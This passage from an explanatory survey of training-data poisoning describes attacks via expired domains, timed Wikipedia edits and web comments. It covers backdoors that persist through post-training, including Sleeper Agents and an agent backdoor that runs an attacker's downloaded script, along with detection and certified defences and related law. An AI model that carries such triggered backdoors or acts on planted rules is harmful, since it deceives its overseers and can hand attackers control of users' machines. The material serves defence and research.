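Some image collections are too large or too legally risky to distribute as files, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the images can change after the list is published. If a web domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain expires, and anyone can then buy it and put a different picture at the listed address. The caption stays the same, so the attacker looks for domains whose captions suit the attack.

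At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, for $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images. On the day another collection, COYO-700M, was released, an attacker could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year and some domain registrations had expired in that time.

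To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten data sets and logged the requests, answering each with an error. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) but keeping the captions. A model trained on this copy gave the target image the attacker's label 60% of the time. The makers of six data sets have since published checksums, which downloaders can use to detect changed images.

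### Editing just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live pages and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopaedia twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, though about a third of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues studied took longer than an hour. If a bad edit is copied before it is undone, it stays in that copy permanently. The copying programs go through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can use the previous copy to predict when they will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues usually predicted this time to within about half an hour, though they knew the true time only to a similar precision.

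An edit fails if it comes after the copy or if somebody undoes it before the copy. Suppose the attacker edits article $i$ at time $s_i$, and the copy happens at some unknown moment between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. Taking the worse end of the interval for each kind of failure, the share of edits that get through is at least

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbf 1\big[s_i\le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]\cdot\Pr\big[\text{the edit is still there at }t_i^{\text{high}}\big]$$

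where $D$ is the set of articles. With the best timing, this came to 6.5% for English Wikipedia. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. These are estimates from edit histories, since the researchers changed no articles. They are cautious about timing but take no account of bans or of limits on how fast an account can edit, and Carlini and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to poison Wikipedia on that scale.

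The share of a training set that timed edits to Wikipedia could poison depends on how much of the set comes from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues estimated that share at up to 0.27% for a collection in which Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data. In Dolma 3, a newer collection, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, and the same calculation gives about 0.004%. But if 250 altered articles were enough to poison a model, and 6.5% of edits ended up in the copy of Wikipedia used for training, an attacker would need only about 3,850 edits.

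### Commenting on other people's pages

Most pretraining text comes from general crawls of the web, and an attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who uses a program to post comments on many ordinary websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers containing the poison. They then ran the pages through the software that the makers of the Dolma 3 dataset use to extract and filter text.

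Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction, which removes menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules on such things as length and repetition then passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together the filters kept 5.5%, so the chance that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training set is

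$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extraction keeps them}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{filters keep the page}}\approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. At that rate, 250 poisoned pages would require attempts on about 190,000 pages. An attacker who tries only pages with comments has about a 4% chance on each, which reduces the number to roughly 6,300.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones, because the filters score each page as a whole and a short comment hardly changes it. Using a language model to rewrite the poison over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, didn't significantly improve its chance of passing.

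The estimate also overstates the attacker's chances in other ways. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall chance to about 0.03%, even before moderators delete any comments. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites and studied one developer's filters. The comparison with 250 documents is also rough, because their comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching that experiment's total tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which would mean posting about 210,000.

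Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they were useless for poisoning training data. The researchers found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots from Common Crawl, because a crawler saves the page before a browser loads the advertisements.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, false claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but random characters survived in only 1.2% and a trigger attached to harmful requests in 6.7%. Rewriting is therefore more likely to remove a backdoor's strange trigger than a false claim written in ordinary sentences.

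### What remains after post-training

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing planted comparisons between two companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. Without poison, the largest model favored the attacker's company in 52.5% of test cases. This rose to 71.5% when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned and to 63.7% when 0.001% were. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned models shrank to 2.6 percentage points at the higher poisoning rate and 2.3 at the lower. At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

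Of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested, only the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive post-training. Safety training includes many refusals but nothing to discourage a model from repeating its prompt after a strange string, which may explain the difference. The trigger for harmful requests still often made the model's answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models, trained on about 5% of the full data set, were too weak to write coherent harmful answers.

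This contrasted with the best-known earlier result on persistence, *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and code with hidden flaws when it stated another. Further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour all failed to remove the backdoor reliably, and it persisted most in the largest models. But they planted it by fine-tuning a finished model on a large amount of malicious data. As Zhang and colleagues object, an attacker who can only publish on the web cannot do this, so the result shows what happens if a strong backdoor already exists.

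Later training can remove even a strong backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data made a trigger work more than 90% of the time. The models then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. When these pairs were clean, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights stopped responding to the trigger, and its answers scored about the same with and without it.

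### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined a more dangerous payload in agents that carry out requests by writing commands for a computer to execute. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so one memorised command gives them lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

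The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with up to 0.1% poison at random positions. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages. The first used about 150,000 examples of commands, general answers and safe behaviour, and the second used about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. They repeated the main experiments with three random starts.

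One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so its own employees would set off the backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested the models on about 1,000 requests for each trigger, with 32 attempts at each request. The table gives the results, in percent, for a poisoning rate of 0.1% after all post-training.

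| Weights | File path, at least one success in 32 tries | File path, per try | Rare string, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues chose the measure based on 32 tries because an agent may meet a trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This measure makes the attack look much stronger than the rate per try does. The successes are also concentrated in some requests. If every try had an independent 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed for 44% of requests, but the observed figure is 10.5%. For many requests, the rare string therefore seems to almost never work, however often the agent repeats them.

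The backdoor was usually weak right after pretraining, when the models had not yet been trained on the format of a conversation. It worked more often after the first stage of post-training, which trained them on that format, and the later stages changed little. For the largest model and the file path, the success rate in 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% at the end. Paths that had never appeared in the poison worked as well as those that had. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, and poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

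Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the kind of request rather than the trigger. The requests with file paths were about setting up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. For the rare string, the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. The reported controls also don't include the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so the poisoned models might have learned to use the attacker's address for set-up work in general.

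### Rules and demonstrations

All the results in the table come from documents that state a rule. For instance, a note about a software change might mention in passing that a certain path calls for a certain command. Hu and colleagues compared these with the older method, in which each document is a sample conversation where the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the command. The sample conversations did far worse. With the largest model, they succeeded at least once in 32 tries for 3.2% of requests with the file path and 0.0% of requests with the rare string.

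The proposed explanation is that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding in conversations, which the clean conversations used in post-training can overwrite. A stated rule teaches something more like a fact, which the clean conversations do not contradict, and the model can then use it in a format the attacker never saw. Not knowing the format is a handicap for an attacker who uses demonstrations. Hu and colleagues wrote their demonstrations in 32 public conversation formats but left out the one the finished agent would use.

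This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it separately. The documents that stated the rule were written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the greater variety may also have helped. Demonstrations can also work. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations in unfamiliar formats, and their gibberish attack lasted through post-training. Writing one exact command in the middle of a useful answer may require a more general association than writing nonsense does.

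Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training. But Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually learn more from the same poison, so the difference might arise during pretraining instead. The success rates also varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized model with the file path. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted preference, not less. Their poison had no trigger and competed with ordinary text about the same companies, and most of their models were smaller. Both results can therefore be right, but they don't support a general rule that larger models preserve poison better.

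### How much of it would have to get through

In a corpus of this size, 0.1% is roughly half a million short documents, which Hu and colleagues added after filtering. An attacker posting such documents as comments would need to post more than 12 million if 4% survived.

With less poison, the backdoor nearly disappeared. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string as the trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of tokens) led to at least one success on 0.8% of requests. With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), the figure was 1.4%, or about 14 requests in 1,000, and 0.07% of individual tries succeeded. The difference is probably random variation, since the smaller amount of poison did better. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so a trace of the backdoor seems to have survived, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

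With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered three model sizes and both triggers. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of documents can make models output gibberish, because this attack had to produce an exact command and was tested after full post-training. But their figure of 250 can't be used to estimate how many documents it takes to hijack an agent.

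### Campaigns on the real web

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI models by flooding the web. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the group suggested that they might be meant for AI crawlers.

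In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues reported much lower figures for four chatbots later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their study, 5% of the answers repeated a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had written little about.

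A citation shows only that a chatbot found an article through web search while answering, not that the article changed the model's weights. To show that a model had learned the claims, a researcher would have to switch off web search and compare the model with one trained without the network's articles. Usually only the developer could make that comparison. The network may well have influenced some models' weights, since its articles are easy to crawl, but neither audit can show that it did.

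Other campaigns are open about their purpose. Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, which it can fill with nonsense. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed faulty material to AI crawlers. It aims to make models worse in general, which takes far more poison than a backdoor does. Nonsense is also the easiest kind of poison to filter out. There is no public evidence that either campaign has damaged a commercial model.

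Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was only displaying advertisements. But their latest copy of the images dated from August 2022, and the search could detect only poisoning through domains that had changed owners. No one has publicly confirmed that a deployed model acquired a backdoor from poisoned web data. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers rarely publish their training data and a backdoor barely affects ordinary test scores.

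## Defences against poisoning and what can be proved about them

A developer who can't be sure that a training set is clean can search the data before training, examine the trained model, or train it further to try to undo any damage. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act. A defence's assumptions about the poison matter more than its stage, because an attacker who knows those assumptions can often design poison that violates them. A good test of a defence therefore includes an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

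### Poison that looks unusual

A basic filter measures how far each sample lies from the average of its class and drops the farthest ones. It would catch the enormous value that dragged the mean upwards in the earlier example. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang defeated several such filters by placing poisoned samples close together, which made them look normal. With 3% poisoned data, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%.

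Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Mądry proposed in 2018, looks at a network's features instead of the raw input. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the samples with one label, and finds the direction $v$ in which their features vary most. With $\mu$ for the average of the features, each sample gets the score

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(\phi(x_i)-\mu)\big)^2$$

The developer removes the samples with the highest scores and trains again. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images labelled "bird" are really cats with a trigger. The features then form two groups, and if the averages of the groups differ by $\delta$, the variance along the line between them grows by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\delta\|^2$. If the clean features have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the extra variance stands out roughly when

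$$\|\delta\|>\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

At a poisoning rate of 5% within the class, the groups must lie about 4.5$\sigma$ apart. At 0.00016%, the rate in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the required distance would be about 790$\sigma$. The comparison is loose because a text corpus has no classes, but it suggests that this kind of statistical test is weakest at the low rates that are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

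Attackers can also keep the groups from separating. In 2023, Qi and colleagues did this by adding some images that had the trigger but kept their correct labels. The network could no longer rely on the trigger alone, and the features of the poisoned images mixed with those of the clean ones.

To find poisoned training data for a language model, a developer can count unusual words or have another model read every sample. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that both methods removed every sample of an older attack that used a strange trigger word. They then tried a subtler attack, in which a model with a hidden preference, such as one for Ronald Reagan, wrote short answers to ordinary requests. They filtered out anything that hinted at the preference, but models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. This happened even when the model that wrote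 the answers came from a different developer, whereas subliminal learning generally did not work between developers' models.

Checks that counted words or used a model to read the samples each caught at most 6% of the poisoned ones, even when the model had a full description of the attack. Having another model rewrite every answer gave mixed results. One student model's rate of naming Reagan as a favourite fell from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

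However, these tests favoured the attacker. In the main experiments, all the training samples were poisoned, so spectral signatures and similar methods had no clean majority to compare the poisoned samples with. The attack also depended on the poison's share of the data rather than its count, since 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider who posts on the web could not reach such a share. The result matters more to a developer who fine-tunes on text from somebody else's model.

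Hu and colleagues point out that when a backdoor needs only a few poisoned samples, a filter has to catch nearly all the poison an attacker submits. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and 25,000 reach the filter, it must remove more than 99% of them. The poison Hu and colleagues used states a rule in ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to distinguish from normal text.

### Traces in the trained model

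Some defences examine the model and ignore the data. The best-known is *Neural Cleanse*, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each label $y$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign $y$ to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j m_j$$

Here $p$ is a pattern, the mask $m$ determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. A patch usually has to cover much of the image to make a clean network read every digit as a 4. If the network has a backdoor that turns digits into 4s, a few pixels in the corner are enough. The method flags any label whose mask is far smaller than the median mask.

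This assumes that the trigger is small and the same in every image. In 2021, Nguyen and Tran evaded the search with a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, leaving no small patch to find. The search is also harder to apply to language models, because they have no short list of labels to check and an optimiser can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel.

Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models. It predicted almost perfectly when one of them was about to misbehave, although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and warned that a backdoor that arose differently might not be as easy to detect this way.

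*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by a group at Microsoft, describes a scanner that exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned samples. The group prompted a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then used the scanner to search the output for fragments that affected the model's attention and answers as a trigger does. The method needs access to the weights and works best when a fixed trigger leads to a fixed response. It may do worse against a rule stated in many wordings, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, because the model then has less text to memorise word for word.

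Questioning the model can also help. Draganov and colleagues asked their models about their favourite things and had another model judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged every test of the models with a constant preference, but also 30% of the tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger, since an auditor would have to guess the trigger to see it.

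### Training the poison away

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger might try to remove the backdoor with more training, which had mixed results in the studies above. In *Sleeper Agents*, training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the behaviour remained but was harder to find.

A developer who has identified the poisoned samples can delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed faster methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust the weights to approximate a model trained without those samples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models, using both targeted and indiscriminate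 poisoning. None of the methods reliably removed the effects of the poisoning, even with a generous amount of computation.

In one test, they added known random noise to some training images as a harmless poison, applied an unlearning method to those images, and checked whether the model still responded to the noise. This can reveal leftover influence that an accuracy score would miss. They suggest that poison moves the weights a long way, and in directions that clean samples hardly affect, so a few more training steps on clean data can't reverse it. This would also explain why clean data dilutes a backdoor so little.

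In these tests, the unlearning methods received the poisoned samples, which a real developer would often lack. Retraining without the poison remains the dependable remedy, but it works only for poison that somebody has found.

### A vote among many models

A certified defence comes with a proof that poisoning could not have changed a given prediction, assuming only that the number of poisoned samples is below some limit. It doesn't depend on detecting those samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certified defence for deep networks.

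The developer divides the training set into $k$ shards, using a hash function to turn each sample into a number that determines its shard. The number depends only on the sample itself, so a new sample cannot move others to different shards. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models vote on every input. Adding or deleting a sample changes one shard and therefore at most one vote. Training must be repeatable, with fixed random seeds and sample order, or a vote could change for other reasons.

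Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_{c'}$ the number for the runner-up. A model that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. Leaving aside the rule for ties, the prediction can't change as long as the number of added and deleted samples is at most

$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}}{2}\right\rfloor$$

An altered sample counts as two changes, because its new version may fall into another shard. The developer doesn't need a clean training set to use this result. If the set contains at most $\rho$ added samples, the clean version differs from it by at most $\rho$ samples, so models trained on the clean version would have given the same answer. This also holds for an input that contains a trigger. The answer may still be wrong, but the poison did not cause the error.

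The winner must lead by more than 500 votes to withstand the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if the vote is unanimous. If 80% of the models choose the winner and 20% choose the runner-up, the developer needs 835.

If the training text of their largest model were divided among 501 models, each would get about 519 million tokens, enough for a model with about 26 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. Training all 501 would take only about one five-hundredth of the original computation, since training computation grows with weights times tokens, but models that small would be useless as assistants. If the models were kept large, every answer would take about 500 times as much computation, and each model would still have only 519 million tokens to learn from.

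Levine and Feizi's results on images show how accuracy depends on the task. The last column gives the largest number of training images an attacker can add or delete while the method still guarantees a correct answer for at least half of the test images.

| Data | Shards | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
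| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 shards, each digit model learns from only about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the errors are spread over the other nine digits, so the correct digit still wins the vote. Models that classify photographs need more examples each. Adding shards raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but it also makes each model weaker, so the models disagree more often and the winning label's lead shrinks.

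If the attacker can change the labels but not the images, every model can train on all the images without their labels, and the developer needs to split only the labels into shards. On CIFAR-10, this method with 1,000 shards gave 89.0% accuracy and a certificate against 392 false labels.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested these defences on a larger problem, a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. One network trained on all the data classified 52.5% of images correctly. Splitting the data into three shards lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and sixteen shards lowered it to 18.3%. Sixteen models can certify a prediction against at most eight changes to the training data. Making the networks narrower cut total training time from 5.3 to 2.9 hours, but classifying the test images took roughly six to eight times as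 long.

Voting also stopped some attacks that used far more poisoned images than its certificate covers. With 32 poisoned images and a large black square as the trigger, the attack success rate was 70.3% against the single network and 22.5% against the vote of sixteen. With 1,281 poisoned images, it was about 99% against both. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, it was 67.4% against the single network and 0.4% against the vote.

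Wang and Feizi explain that splitting the data leaves the poisoning rate in each shard about the same but lowers the number of poisoned samples, which weakens these attacks. This fits the finding that a backdoor in a language model needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. If 250 such documents fell evenly into three shards, each model would train on about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed in every model Souly and colleagues trained. A few shards might therefore stop an attack of that size, though there would be no proof that they do. An attacker who knew about the split could plant three times as many documents.

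### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and changing one token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that the poison can't change the answer. Validity means that the poison can't make the model give a particular harmful answer. Validity is often enough, and it is usually easier to prove because votes for several harmless wordings don't help the attacker.

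They fine-tuned a model with about a billion weights to choose the right software tool for a request, using 50,000 examples in 500 shards. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the set, to make the vote choose a wrong tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 versions one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 seconds.

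The guarantees for ordinary text are much shorter. With preference data split into 20 shards, the best method certified only about eight tokens on average against a single poisoned example. The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data. All the voting models start from the same pretrained weights, so if those weights contain a backdoor, every model can inherit it and they may agree on the attacker's answer.

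### Limits on any defence

The cost of voting raises the question of whether a better method could avoid it. Kearns and Li set an early limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which they first presented in 1988. Suppose two possible rules agree on every input except one rare kind, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of clean data. The attacker controls a share $\beta$ of the training samples and uses all of them to show the rare kind with the wrong label. The learner sees correct labels for it at a rate of $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and wrong ones at a rate of $\beta$. When the two are equal,

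$$\beta=(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

and the data look the same whichever rule is true. No algorithm can then guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. To guarantee an error of 1%, for example, the poisoning rate must stay below about 0.99%.

The proof assumes that the learner has no other information and must work for any distribution of inputs, including one chosen to make learning difficult. Real data may be easier to learn from, and a small amount of poison forces only a small overall error. The limit is more serious for rare subjects, because an attacker needs only about as many false samples as there are true ones, as with the false medical claim above.

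Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a more general limit. If the best possible learner needs $n$ clean samples to get a given input right, a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. With more poison than that, a random draw of $n$ samples would usually contain some. They prove this for three simplified problems, including memorisation, where each input has its own unrelated label. If an input makes up one sample in every $m$, a learner needs about $m$ samples to see it, so the limit is about $N/m$, the number of times the input occurs in the whole set.

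The proofs assume an attacker who knows how the clean data arise and can delete samples as well as add them. They exclude learners that favour the right label before seeing any data. Nobody has proved the conjecture for natural images or language. If it is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models in the vote learn from as few samples as possible. The number of samples needed, $n$, is not fixed, and a learner that needs fewer can tolerate more poison. By changing only the data augmentation, Wang and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned samples that the defence is certified to withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

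### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor can't be told from a natural feature without further assumptions. For example, if many photographs labelled "boat" have a small watermark, one photographer may have stamped all her boat pictures, or an attacker may have planted the watermark as a trigger. If the training set is identical in both cases, no test of the data can show which happened.

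This argument applies to a defender who knows nothing about how the data was produced. Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the trigger is the feature with the greatest effect on predictions, and derive a detector with a guarantee. An attacker could respond with a weaker trigger. A developer might reply that the watermark's origin doesn't matter, because a model that calls anything with a watermark a boat is faulty either way. But the developer still has to decide which features are faults, and some odd features are useful.

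*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show how an attacker who trains a model for a customer can hide a backdoor in it. One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a check to the model so that it gives the attacker's answer when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A customer who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find one that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which most cryptographers accept.

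Someone who reads the model's code could still notice the check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who can inspect every weight, by choosing the model's supposedly random numbers from a rigged distribution. The proof covers only certain simple types of model and relies on the less familiar assumption that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard to solve. Both results apply to a company that buys a model or outsources its training, and neither shows that an outsider can plant an undetectable backdoor by poisoning data.

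A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for cases where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the true rule $f$ is linear. For any shift $r$,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

The customer picks a random $r$, queries the model on $x+r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Even if $x$ contains a trigger, the two inputs the model receives look random, and almost certainly neither contains the trigger. Repeating this with new shifts and taking the median corrects occasional errors, and the customer never learns whether there was a backdoor. Image recognition and language do not follow a rule that would let the customer recover the answer for $x$ this way, and a photograph with a large random shift added is no longer a photograph. The method therefore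 shows that a defence need not begin with detection, but it does not fix current models.

### Records, snapshots and limits on agents

Since no test of the data or the model is reliable, developers also need controls on how both are handled. One is a provenance record, which lists each document's source, collection date and processing history. It doesn't show whether a document is false, but if a source turns out to be poisoned, the developer can use the record to find everything that came from that source and every model trained on it.

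Publishing a fixed snapshot of the data, or checksums as some makers of image collections now do, stops attackers from changing the data unnoticed later. But a checksum also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, and it cannot detect poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed it. For an encyclopaedia, copying the articles in random order would prevent attackers from timing their edits, and a delay before release would give volunteers time to undo vandalism.

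Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Their backdoored agent had to run a command that downloaded a script, whatever the trigger was. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the access the agent needs, and block every command not on an approved list. The developer can also require a person's consent for high-risk steps. These controls depend on recognising a dangerous action, which is harder if the payload is a subtle security flaw in otherwise useful code. They also do not stop a chatbot from repeating a false claim it has learned.

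### Guidance and law

Official guidance mostly recommends the same measures. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes data cleaning, trigger reconstruction and checks on downloaded data, and discusses their limitations. It is voluntary and sets no standard that a model must meet.

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security*, non-binding guidance written with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, it advises organisations to counter poisoning by verifying where data comes from when they collect it and running quality controls. The guidance also recommends checksums and digital signatures, so that organisations can tell whether someone has altered their data.

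Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. The article does not specify how much poisoning a system must withstand or which defence would be enough.

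The obligation does not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

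## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An attacker who can't touch the training data can still change the inputs of the finished model. Let $x$ be an input whose correct class is $c$, and let $p(c'\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a class $c'$. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the standard definition. The altered input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

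$$\arg\max_{c'}\,p(c'\mid x+\delta)\neq c\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

The model must output a wrong class, and the change $\delta$ must stay within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one chosen by the attacker. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the target class and looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce it. They made AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, label photographs of other things as ostriches, with an average change of about 1.7 of the 255 brightness levels.

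### Two ways to measure a change

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. The two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\qquad\qquad\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

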